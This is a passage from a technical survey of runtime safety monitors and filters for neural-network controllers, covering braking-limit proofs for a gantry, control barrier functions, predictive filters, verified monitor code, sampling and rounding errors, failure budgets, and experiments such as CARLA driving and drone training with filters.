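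The case for assuming arbitrary behaviour is stronger wherever a simple limit is enough, because its evidence consists of physical measurements, which stay valid when the warehouse retrains its network. Estimates are still needed for what the limit cannot cover, such as shared sensors and blind corners. The warehouse can use them with little risk if they only ever make the envelope stricter. For example, a confidence monitor could lower the robot's speed limit from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second when the camera image looks unfamiliar. If the monitor failed to react, the fixed limit would still apply, and if it reacted without cause, the robot would lose time. A monitor that raised the limit when confidence was high would fall under usage level A1 and would need the reliability that nobody can yet demonstrate for the network.

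## Mathematical proof that the limits hold

If a designer assumes that the learned controller may send any command, the monitor must handle every command, and there are too many to test. A mathematical proof can cover them all by showing that if the machine starts in its safe set, the fallback can keep it there whatever the learned controller does. The proof does not depend on the network, which is usually too large to analyse directly, so retraining the network does not invalidate the proof.

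### A gantry axis and a wall

One example is a gantry, a frame that carries a tool along rails, with a wall at the end of one axis. A learned controller drives the motor, while a monitor measures position and speed and controls a brake. The tool approaches the wall at 1.5 metres per second. The brake slows the tool at 2 metres per second squared, starting 0.2 seconds after the monitor triggers it.

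Adding the distance covered during the delay to the braking distance gives 0.86 metres. This assumes constant speed during the delay, but a controller that may send any command may also accelerate. If the motor can accelerate the axis at 1 metre per second squared, the axis needs 1.04 metres to stop. A monitor set to 0.86 metres would let the axis hit the wall at 0.85 metres per second, even with every part working.

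| Case | Travel during the delay | Speed when the brake acts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay | 0.30 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.86 m |
| Controller accelerates during the delay | 0.32 m | 1.7 m/s | 0.72 m | 1.04 m |
| Controller accelerates, worn brake (1 m/s²) | 0.32 m | 1.7 m/s | 1.45 m | 1.77 m |

In general, the distance needed from speed *v* is

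*D*(*v*) = *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b*

where *τ* is the delay, *a* the motor's highest acceleration and *b* the brake's lowest deceleration. This is the rule for following distance on the road, with a stationary wall in place of the car in front. Let *d* be the distance to the wall. The proof then has five steps:

1. While *d* is greater than *D*(*v*), the controller may send any command. Position and speed change continuously, so the axis cannot come too close without first reaching the point where *d* equals *D*(*v*).
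2. At that point the monitor triggers the brake. During the delay, the axis travels at most *vτ* + ½*aτ*², and its speed rises to at most *v* + *aτ*.
3. The brake then stops the axis within (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b*.
4. These two distances add up to *D*(*v*), so the axis stops at or before the wall.
5. The brake stays closed until the axis can move away safely, and the argument starts again from step 1.

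The proof uses only one fact about the controller, the motor's highest acceleration. It relies much more heavily on the brake. If wear cuts the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to this machine. The axis then needs 1.77 metres to stop, but the monitor still triggers 1.04 metres from the wall, so the axis hits the wall at 1.2 metres per second.

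### Reachability analysis

Two variables, position and speed, describe the gantry axis, so a designer can work out its safe set by hand. For more complicated machines, Hess and colleagues survey three methods.

Reachability analysis treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses commands to keep the machine away from harm, and the other chooses disturbances, such as wind, to drive it towards harm. A state is safe if the first player can always win from it. Suppose a dragging cable can accelerate the gantry towards the wall by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. In the worst case the cable always pulls this hard, which raises the acceleration to 1.1 and lowers the braking to 1.9, so the axis needs 1.10 metres to stop instead of 1.04.

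A computer solves the game by laying a grid over all possible states and working out which ones lead to harm. The result is the largest possible safe set, so the monitor intervenes only when necessary. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the gantry needs 10,000 points, while an arm with six joints would need 10²⁴ to cover its six angles and six speeds. Engineers can split a machine into subsystems or use a finer grid only where it matters, but Hess and colleagues still consider the method intractable for machines with many variables. The grid also introduces numerical errors at the edge of the set, where accuracy matters most.

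### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, gives each state a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The method builds on a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942, under which a machine stays in the set if the margin is not falling anywhere on the edge. Barrier functions extend this condition to the inside of the set. In every state, at least one permitted command must satisfy

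rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as the machine nears the edge. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's.

For a gantry with no delay, the margin *h* is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*²/2*b*. With *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, a barrier filter starts to brake an axis moving at 1.5 metres per second when it is 1.31 metres from the wall. A monitor that brakes only at the last safe moment starts at 0.56 metres. The barrier filter brakes gently at first, which makes the motion smoother, but it intervenes earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lets the designer adjust this trade-off with one number, the share of the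 margin that the machine may use in one time step.

Finding a valid function is the hardest step. Hess and colleagues report that no general recipe exists and that handmade functions usually exclude many safe states. Sum-of-squares programming searches for polynomial functions automatically, but it typically requires the machine's equations to be polynomial too. The 2025 method instead starts from safe sets that engineers have already established.

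Running the filter takes less computation than designing it. For many machines, each command requires solving only a small optimisation problem. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the solution, so there is no need to run a general-purpose solver many times a second.

The standard condition ignores disturbances. Robust versions require it to hold for every disturbance in a stated range, which means infinitely many conditions. Hobbs and colleagues show that for a common class of models, if the range has flat sides, like a box, checking its corners is enough.

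### Predictive filters

A predictive filter needs only a small safe set that is easy to establish, such as standing still in front of the wall. At each step, it searches for a plan that starts with the network's command, breaks no limit and ends in that small set within a fixed time. If such a plan exists, the command goes through. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that allows such a plan.

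The length of the plan limits the machine's speed. Hess and colleagues simulate an object that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with plans of 30 steps of 0.05 seconds each, or 1.5 seconds in total. The object can stop in that time from at most 7.5 metres per second, so the filter cannot approve a higher speed even far from any obstacle. The gantry axis would need at least 0.75 seconds of planned braking. As plans get longer, the permitted region grows and approaches the largest possible safe set.

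The filter has to do this work while the machine is moving. Hess and colleagues warn that if the machine's equations are nonlinear, it is difficult to guarantee a maximum computing time or that the solver will find an answer. For barrier filters, which also solve an optimisation problem, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for cases where the solver finds no solution. A predictive filter would need one too, and the backup would need its own safety argument. For a gantry, the formula worked out by hand is the better choice because the monitor can evaluate it in a few lines of code.

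### Proving the code

The theorem is about a formula, but the device runs compiled code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks compiled monitors against their source in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. After a compiler translates a Copilot monitor into C, the tool proves that, for any input, the monitor and the C code trigger the same responses with the same data at every step. It also proves either that the C code cannot crash or that it crashes only where the original monitor would.

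This work exposed several bugs in the Copilot compiler. One made the C version of the sign function return 1 for an input of zero, where the specification gave 0. A gantry monitor that used this function to find the direction of travel could treat a stationary axis as moving.

Scott and colleagues built the tool in just under a year by relying on existing software. Its users therefore still have to trust several things:

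- the Clang compiler, which the tool uses with optimisation switched off, although users may switch it on for the final product;
- the tool's own models of Copilot and of the compiled code;
- the functions that respond to a trigger, which users write themselves (on the gantry, the function that closes the brake);
- the accuracy of the arithmetic, because by default the tool checks only that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order.

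A system called VeriPhy extends the proof further, from the model of a machine to machine code for several types of processor, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). The resulting program corrects unsafe commands and reports when the machine departs from the model. On the gantry, it could report that the brake was slowing it at only 1 metre per second squared. But if the first sign of wear came during an emergency stop, the report would arrive too late, so the warehouse would still have to test the brake regularly.

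Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied related tools to a car with a neural controller on a single-lane highway. They proved that the car never collides with a car ahead or behind, however long the trip, if its commands stay within a proved set of limits. The proof holds even if reaction time and brake force vary, as long as the car reacts at least once every *T* seconds and its brakes achieve a stated minimum force.

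The tools derive a check on each command from such a proof. In a simplified example, the controller sets the velocity *v* directly and must keep the position *p* above zero. The check is *p* + *Tv* > 0, which means that the car could keep the new velocity for *T* seconds without reaching zero. A designer can use the check in three ways:

- a monitor replaces any command that fails;
- a shield picks the network's most likely action among those that pass;
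- an analysis before deployment searches for any state in which the network would fail.

If the analysis finds no such state, the network can run without a monitor. The result applies only to that version of the network, so a warehouse that retrains every week would have to repeat the analysis each time.

### Timing and sampling

The gantry proof holds only if the delay never exceeds 0.2 seconds. If the brake once took 0.3 seconds, the axis would need about 1.3 metres to stop. Evidence about timing is often weaker than evidence about logic. Scott and colleagues worked with NASA's Langley Research Center on drone monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. They supported the monitors' code with a proof, but used randomised tests and measurements to show that its running time and memory use were bounded. The longest delay observed in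 such tests may be shorter than the longest possible.

Step 1 of the gantry proof also assumes that the monitor watches continuously. A monitor that takes a reading every 0.05 seconds may find the axis just short of the trigger point and take its next reading after the axis has passed it. The designer can count the interval as extra delay, which raises the distance from 1.04 to 1.17 metres. Taking a reading every millisecond instead adds less than 3 millimetres.

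Barrier filters have a less obvious sampling problem. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that the usual guarantee requires the filter to recalculate infinitely fast. They simulated a simple system based on quadrotor data, and it left the safe set even though the filter ran every millisecond. This happened because in some states the command has no immediate effect on the margin, so the filter accepts any command, which then stays in force until the next calculation.

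The gantry has such states too. When the axis is stationary, acceleration does not at first change the margin *d* − *v*²/2*b*. If the axis is resting against the wall, the filter therefore lets the motor push the axis into the wall for one interval. The axis would move about 2 millimetres too far before the filter stopped it if each interval lasted 0.05 seconds, but less than a thousandth of a millimetre if each lasted one millisecond.

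*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) argues that violations between samples can be inconsequential at high sampling rates, and perhaps too small to detect. That is reasonable for the gantry, where the designer can set the software limit a centimetre before the real wall. The argument is less reassuring for the simulated quadrotor, which left its safe set even at a high sampling rate.

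Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a method for keeping the machine in the original safe set between samples as well. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions and calculates the longest safe sampling interval. Brunke and colleagues suggest steering towards a known safe controller whenever the command has little effect on the margin.

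### Rounding and numerical error

The exact trigger distance for the gantry is 1.0425 metres. If the logic unit stores it to the nearest centimetre, as 1.04, the axis can touch the wall at 0.1 metres per second. Rounding up to 1.05 would avoid this, and the limit would trigger less than a centimetre farther from the wall than necessary.

Similar errors can occur in the software that searches for a proof. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) note that sum-of-squares programs suffer from floating-point errors, and that some other solvers solve only an approximate version of the problem. Researchers also often replace functions such as the cosine with approximations, or leave out a small region where the calculation is awkward.

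LLM2Cert has a language model propose a barrier function and, where necessary, a controller. Separate software must then prove every condition exactly. This software combines solvers that search for a counterexample with tools built around Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks each step. In one example, a condition contained a cosine and applied to an unbounded plane. Only one of the four solvers could handle such a condition, but it ran out of time after 30 seconds. A Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt.

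The system proved 81 of 105 test problems, including 22 that the solvers alone could not settle. As with Sha's sorting program, nobody has to trust the part that proposes the answer, because a simpler part checks it. The problems are still small compared with those that many robots present. The six-joint arm has twelve variables, while the test set counts five as high-dimensional and has only 25 problems with that many.

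Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, are building a library of control theory in the same proof assistant. A certificate checked in Lean no longer depends on a solver's floating-point arithmetic, and Lean can recheck it whenever the system changes. They warn that Lean does not guarantee that the definitions are right. If an engineer defined the gantry's position as the centre of a carriage 40 centimetres long, Lean would accept a correct proof that the centre never passes the wall, but the front edge could still hit the wall when the centre was 20 centimetres away.

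### Testing the switching logic

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and observe that a second monitor would need a third to check it. Supporters of the Simplex architecture respond by keeping the switching logic simple enough to analyse. Model checking, in which a program explores every reachable combination of modes and signals, suits such simple logic. A gantry monitor might have four modes (normal, braking, stopped and reset), so a complete search would be quick.

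The search can find faults that the braking formula misses. After a worst-case stop, the axis is right at the wall. If an operator presses reset and the brake opens, the controller can accelerate towards the wall for 0.2 seconds before the brake acts again, and the axis moves 3 centimetres too far. The monitor must therefore permit only movement away from the wall. A model checker can find this fault only if the model includes the reset button and the delay.

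Engineers then have to test the real device. The tests should concentrate on the delay, the acceleration and the braking force, which the proof assumes. The proof covers every command, so engineers don't have to reproduce everything the network might do. They can drive the axis towards a soft barrier with the heaviest load while the controller commands full acceleration, then repeat the test with a disconnected sensor or a logic unit that restarts during a stop.

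### Can a filter bring the chance of losing control to zero?

Hess and colleagues claim that an ideal filter reduces the chance of losing control to zero. This follows from the definition of a safe set, since a machine that never leaves the set always has a safe command available. The claim holds if engineers know every possible disturbance, state and command, measure them accurately, and have a certified safe set. The analysis also assumes they know exactly where the machine is, how fast it is moving and which states are harmful.

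Hess and colleagues explain why real machines do not meet these conditions. Some disturbances are unknown or change over time. Sensors are noisy, and objects can be temporarily hidden from view. Engineers often infer the safe set from measurements, so its edge is uncertain too. For the gantry, a technician may have measured forty stops, none weaker than 2.2 metres per second squared, which makes it likely but not certain that the brake always achieves 2 metres per second squared.

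Even so, they write that a filter can drive the probability "arbitrarily close to zero", which seems too strong. That would require the assumptions to be arbitrarily certain, and a proof cannot make its own assumptions more certain.

Engineers may exclude an extreme disturbance from the proof if they show that it is rare enough or lies outside the intended conditions of use. If a forklift knocks the gantry once in ten years, for example, they can leave the collision out of the proof, but they still have to count the resulting harm elsewhere in the risk equation.

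According to Hess and colleagues, proving a safe set may also take as much effort as validating the controller it supervises, depending on the number of variables and the uncertainty of the model. This weakens the case for a filter on a complicated machine, although the proof still holds after the controller is retrained. Engineers also still have to find the hazards themselves. The gantry's filter, for example, is proven to protect the wall, but not a hand that gets between the carriage and the rail.

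When sensors are noisy, a designer can replace the yes-or-no guarantee with a probability. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, divide a machine's possible states into small boxes. For each box, they calculate in advance the lowest probability that the machine will stay safe for a fixed time, and store the results in a table. During operation, the monitor averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the machine is to be in that box.

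Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the result never overstates safety on average if the model is conservative and the position estimates are well calibrated, meaning that estimates given with 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. They tested the method on simulated water tanks. An engineer who used it on a gantry would need separate evidence that both conditions hold.

### When the model and the machine differ

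A proof can fail in practice because the surroundings differ from the model. Prebet and colleagues found inconsistencies between the written specification for their car and the simulator where two networks had been trained. After trying to correct the inconsistencies, they still found many cases in which the networks acted unsafely. The specification and simulator disagreed even though they belonged to the same exercise, so a model of a busy factory is likely to need at least as much checking.

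The surroundings can also change after the proof is complete, for example when someone leaves a pallet half a metre in front of the gantry's wall. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the proof only around the new obstacle. The method first adapts the existing barrier function in that region and changes the controller there if necessary. It then checks that the machine can pass safely between the old and new regions.

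The repair method succeeded in every case on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and, where it succeeded, took 17.3 times as long on average. The repair reduced the controllers' performance by 16.2%. It is fast enough for a pallet left in place for a week, but too slow for a person stepping onto the rails. Lv and colleagues likewise consider run-time monitors better for brief changes. The repair also starts only after the machine's perception system has detected the obstacle, so the old proof would stay in use if the system missed a pallet.

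### A proof in the failure budget

The warehouse budget allows a working monitor to miss 1 demand in 100,000. With a proof, the monitor can miss a demand only while one of the assumptions is false, so the designer budgets for the assumptions instead of for each type of demand:

| Assumption about the gantry | How it could become false | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The brake achieves at least 2 m/s² | Wear, oil or a heavier load | Regular brake tests |
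| The brake acts within 0.2 seconds | An overloaded processor or a sticking brake | Timing analysis and measurement |
| The motor adds at most 1 m/s² | A technician changes the drive settings | A separate current limit |
| The measured position is correct | The position sensor slips | A second sensor of a different type |
| The wall is where the model places it | Someone leaves a pallet on the rails | Inspection or a scanner |

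If the five assumptions share the allowance equally, each may be false for at most 2 demands in a million. Adding the probabilities gives a cautious estimate even if one cause makes several assumptions false at once.

A more cautious assumption about braking requires more space but is more likely to hold. Suppose the brakes deliver less than 2 metres per second squared on 1 demand in 10,000, and less than 1 on 1 demand in 10 million. A monitor that triggers at 1.04 metres from the wall could then fail on 1 demand in 10,000 because of the brakes alone, which is ten times the whole allowance. Triggering at 1.77 metres reduces this to 1 in 10 million. If there isn't room for the longer distance, the monitor can instead limit the gantry's speed to 1.07 metres per second at 1.04 metres from the wall.

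The proof removes some design faults from the budget, such as a monitor set to 0.86 metres that might pass hundreds of tests and fail only when the controller accelerated at the last moment. An assessor who has seen a checked proof of the formula and the code can reasonably lower the estimated probability that the monitor is imperfect, but should keep it above zero because the definitions or the checking tools may contain errors. The hardware part of the budget does not change, since the proof assumes that the brake closes when the monitor triggers it.

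False trips need a separate requirement, because a gantry that never moves would also satisfy the theorem. After retraining, the warehouse can keep the proof but must recheck any assumption that the network can affect. For example, if the network learns to make the gantry carry two loads at once, the gantry's deceleration may fall below 2 metres per second squared the first time it does so.

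## Experiments that pair learned controllers with monitors

Popov and Strigini's theory predicts that a monitor's coverage can fall when the controller improves, because the remaining demands may be the ones the monitor handles worst. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this happens as a driving network gets more training.

### A driving network at five stages of training

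The network learned to drive a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source city simulator, by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The researchers saved a copy of the network at each of five stages of training. Their monitor had no learned components. It compared successive scans from a laser scanner (lidar), which the network did not use, to estimate the speed of objects ahead, and it braked when the car came too close to one.

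Each copy of the network drove the same 2,400 trips, made up of 150 routes at four traffic levels with four random variations of each. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers recorded the network's actions as it drove every trip without the monitor. They then replayed each trip that ended in a crash, letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before impact. Coverage was the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented. If they had repeated the trips with the monitor on throughout, a single false alarm could have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard.

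The second and fifth stages give the clearest comparison:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |
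| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.154 → 0.174 |

After the extra training, the network crashed 31% less often by itself but 13% more often when paired with the monitor. An engineer who measured coverage at the second stage and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at the fifth stage, 39% below the true figure.

Chance would produce a fall in coverage this large less than 1% of the time, even if only 100 of the 600 trips at the easiest level had ended in a crash at each stage. But coverage also fell between the second and third stages, when the network got worse rather than better. With the monitor on, the fifth-stage car was safer than the first-, third- and fourth-stage cars at every traffic level, so only an owner who had put the second stage into service would have lost safety by updating to the fifth.

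Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists and do not estimate how common it is. Their car was immature, since even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. They trained the network only once, so a second training run might show a different trend. Their monitor could not cause a crash, because it braked only when a crash was already certain. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe frames. At ten frames a second, even the lower rate means a false alarm every 25 seconds on average, so a car that obeyed every alarm would hardly be usable.

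### One filter on several controllers

A more recent experiment, designed for a different purpose, provides a partial check. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a game played by simulated four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team trained controllers by four standard methods without a safety filter, then added the same filter to all of them.

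The filter's benefit varied widely. For one controller, it cut the share of games with a safety violation from 30.9% to 8.5%, a reduction of 72%. For another, which had been the safest of the four without the filter, it cut the share from 15.8% to 12.4%, a reduction of 22%. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, the filter made no measurable difference to that same controller.

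These figures are consistent with the idea that coverage is a property of a controller and monitor together. But they are weaker evidence than the replayed crashes, because an intervention changes everything that follows in the game, including what the opponent does. The 22% reduction is also within the variation between training runs. The filter is a neural network, so an engineer can infer little about a rule-based limit from its success rate.

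### Training with the monitor active

The driving network in CARLA was trained without its monitor. Many developers prefer to keep the monitor on during training, which protects the machine while it learns and lets the controller adapt to the interventions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the effect of this on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The position limits were set 5% inside the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have broken them.

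The team used a predictive filter and, in some training runs, deducted points from the drone's score in proportion to the square of each correction. They trained each type of controller five times and tested it from 100 starting positions, with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
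| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

When the penalty was small, the drone flew well with the filter on and hardly at all with it off. For such a controller, a designer could not use the relaxed PFH of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ from the warehouse budget and would have to use the 5 × 10⁻⁸ that applies to arbitrary commands. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on the filter with almost no loss of performance. All the controllers still broke limits with the filter off, so a penalty reduces the demand rate, but not to zero.

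A larger study had found that a controller's dependence on its monitor is partly due to chance. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with and without a monitor. The pendulum controllers in their tables did equally well with and without it. In two-dimensional docking, controllers trained with the monitor and no penalty succeeded in 92% of attempts with it and 34% without. Adding a penalty changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking with a penalty, the controllers succeeded slightly more often without the monitor (92%) than with it (89%).

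Controllers trained with identical settings could differ because of the random numbers used in training, so a warehouse cannot assume its next controller will depend on the limiter as little as the last one did. The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 per intervention, against a reward of 1 for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues did not vary it. The drone results suggest a larger penalty might have worked better. Controllers depended less on monitors that switched to a backup at the last moment, using limits worked out in advance, than on monitors that made small corrections earlier. The most reliable method was to train without any monitor and penalise actual violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine near people.

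Few of these experiments count interventions, although setting a failure budget requires that count. One exception is *Learning When to Act* (2026), in which controllers normally choose both a command and how long to hold it. When the researchers fixed the holding time in a pendulum task, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the backup controller was in control most of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a drifting car's filter made fewer corrections as training went on, but illustrates this with only three training episodes. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) aims to lower the demand rate directly by alternating training steps that improve the task with steps that make the commands safer.

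This work leaves largely untested whether training teaches a controller to exploit a monitor's flaws, because the filters had few. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recorded no violations during training in two tasks, each repeated five times, with a filter that meets the conditions of its safety proof. In the drone simulation, the filter's model was also nearly exact. The largest error the researchers found was 0.0205 (in the units of the drone's state), and the filter allowed for all of it.

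Their experiments with a real drone were less reassuring. The largest error was 0.1267, but because of outliers the researchers designed the filter for errors only up to 0.0515, so its guarantee did not cover some disturbances they had already observed. To test directly whether a controller exploits a monitor, researchers could plant a known blind spot in the monitor, train the controller with the monitor on, and compare how often the controller breaks the limit inside and outside the blind spot. Terrosi and colleagues propose a related experiment, feeding the monitor's alarms into training and checking whether coverage falls further.

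### A Simplex monitor on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built the full arrangement on two physical machines in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). On each machine, one chip runs two isolated systems under a hypervisor, software that divides a computer's processors and memory between separate operating systems. One system runs the neural network. The other runs the monitor and the backup controller, and it is the only system that can drive the motors.

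The first machine is a pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm must keep upright. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and arm:

index = **x**ᵀ*P***x**

Here **x** lists the two angles and two speeds, measured from the balanced position, and *P* is a matrix chosen so that the backup controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. In the recorded test, a push upset the network's control, and the monitor switched to the backup, which restored balance.

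To check the boundary, the researchers simulated states along it while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the backup succeeded from all of them. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require the monitor to predict one step ahead, because a bad command could carry the rod past the recoverable region before the next check. They left this prediction out to save computing time, and because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem had never occurred in their tests.

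The timing test was too short to show that missed deadlines are rare. It covered 10,000 control cycles, or 40 seconds of operation, and the slowest cycle took 3.976 milliseconds against a deadline of 4. If the cycles were independent, the absence of a missed deadline would show with 95% confidence only that misses are rarer than about 1 cycle in 3,300, or one every 13 seconds. On this pendulum, a late command from the network is not dangerous in itself, because the monitor detects the missing message and can use the backup, but it would raise the demand rate.

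The second machine is a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. Its monitor reads a lidar ten times a second and applies a limit of 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone around obstacles, 1 metre per second in a nearer zone, and a full stop in the nearest. An operator must then confirm before the network can drive again. The team tested the rover in three ways:

- they commanded nearly full speed towards a wall, and the rover stopped before hitting it;
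- they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds;
- they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, and the rover completed its 20-metre course with the zones slowing it at the bends.

Nesti and colleagues observed no false stops and no missed obstacles, but they do not report the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate coverage. The tests show that the mechanism works on real hardware.

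The researchers made the side zones narrow because the corridor was only two metres wide and wider zones would have caused constant false stops. They considered this safe because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is in the untrusted half of the system, and the imitation attack overrode it. A few lines of code on the monitor's side could enforce the same limit, so the safety of the narrow zones would no longer depend on the network.

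### Faults in sensors, computers and brakes

Most of these experiments introduce faults into the learned controller and assume that the monitor's own equipment works. Nesti and colleagues leave sensor faults out of scope and recommend a separate fault detector. In their CARLA tests, Bansal and colleagues make the learned layer miss a parked obstacle in the car's own lane or the next one. They assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stay still. Their lidar takes two readings a second, so a car at 10 metres per second would travel 5 metres between readings.

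In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a faulty monitor. They ran OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in a simulator and falsified its estimate of the distance to the car ahead by amounts such as 10, 15 and 38 metres. They tested it with a rule-based emergency brake off, on with an independent sensor, and on with the same falsified distance. They concluded that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking.

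The braking rule shows how a shared fault affects the monitor. The rule triggers braking when the time to collision falls below the car's speed divided by 3.8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 50 miles per hour behind one travelling at 30 should start to brake when the gap is 53 metres. If the fault adds 38 metres to the measured gap, braking starts when the true gap is only 15 metres. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, such cases belong in the term for shared equipment.

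Other researchers inject more realistic faults, mainly into the driving system. *FaultGene* (2026) runs driving software on real computing hardware, delays its sensor data, shifts the sensors out of alignment and flips individual bits in the processors. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies camera and lidar faults to Apollo, an industrial driving system, and uses a search algorithm to find the settings that cause safety violations. Physical experiments supported its findings. Such a search exposes weaknesses well, but it favours harmful faults, so the share of tests that end in a violation is not an estimate of how often faults do harm in service.

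*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that research on sensor faults in vehicles has been comparatively limited. It classifies the faults of outward-facing sensors and provides software to simulate them in recorded data. An engineer could use the altered recordings to test whether a monitor recognises a dirty lens or a dead laser channel. The recordings cannot show what the vehicle would do next, because they do not change when it brakes.

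None of these experiments weakens the brake during a stop, though this test would be simple to add to a simulator. For the warehouse robot, an engineer could reduce the deceleration from 2 to 1 metre per second squared, repeat a set of recorded demands and count how many the limiter still handles. The count would depend on the network, since one that approaches people slowly leaves more room to stop with a worn brake.

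### Using the results in a failure budget

The experiments differ mainly in how they isolate the monitor's contribution.

| Experiment | Design | Best suited to estimating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrosi and colleagues | Replays the same crashes with a monitor | Coverage at each stage of training | Harm from false trips |
| Wu and colleagues | Adds one filter to several controllers | Differences in benefit between controllers | Later events change after an intervention |
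| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Trains with the filter, then removes it | Dependence on the filter | Blind spots in the filter |
| Nesti and colleagues | Runs a monitor on physical machines | Response time and correct switching | Too few events for a rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Corrupts data that the monitor may share | Effect of a shared fault | How often the fault occurs |

For the warehouse, the replay method is the most useful of these. After each retraining, the warehouse could run the old and new networks through the same simulated aisles, record every demand, and replay the demands with the limiter on. This would give a demand rate and a coverage for each network, and show whether skids are more frequent with the new one. The warehouse should then run complete journeys with the limiter on from the start, to count false trips and any harm they cause.

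If the simulator represents the limiter correctly, a single missed demand within the limiter's stated scope would disprove any claim that its design is perfect.

Fault injection can be used to estimate the share of injected faults that a self-test detects, which is the diagnostic coverage if the mix of faults is realistic. Data from parts in service are needed to estimate how often sensors stick or springs break, and what fraction of failures disable two parts at once, because fault injection cannot provide these figures.

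The miss rate of a working monitor is the hardest quantity to estimate. At 30 kilometres per hour, the fifth-stage car in CARLA would crash about five times an hour with its monitor on. The warehouse budget allows a working limiter one missed demand in a million hours, a rate five million times lower. A network good enough to meet that budget would no longer make most of the errors on which the researchers measured 58% coverage, so that figure can't be applied to it. Nor could a much higher figure from an equally immature network.

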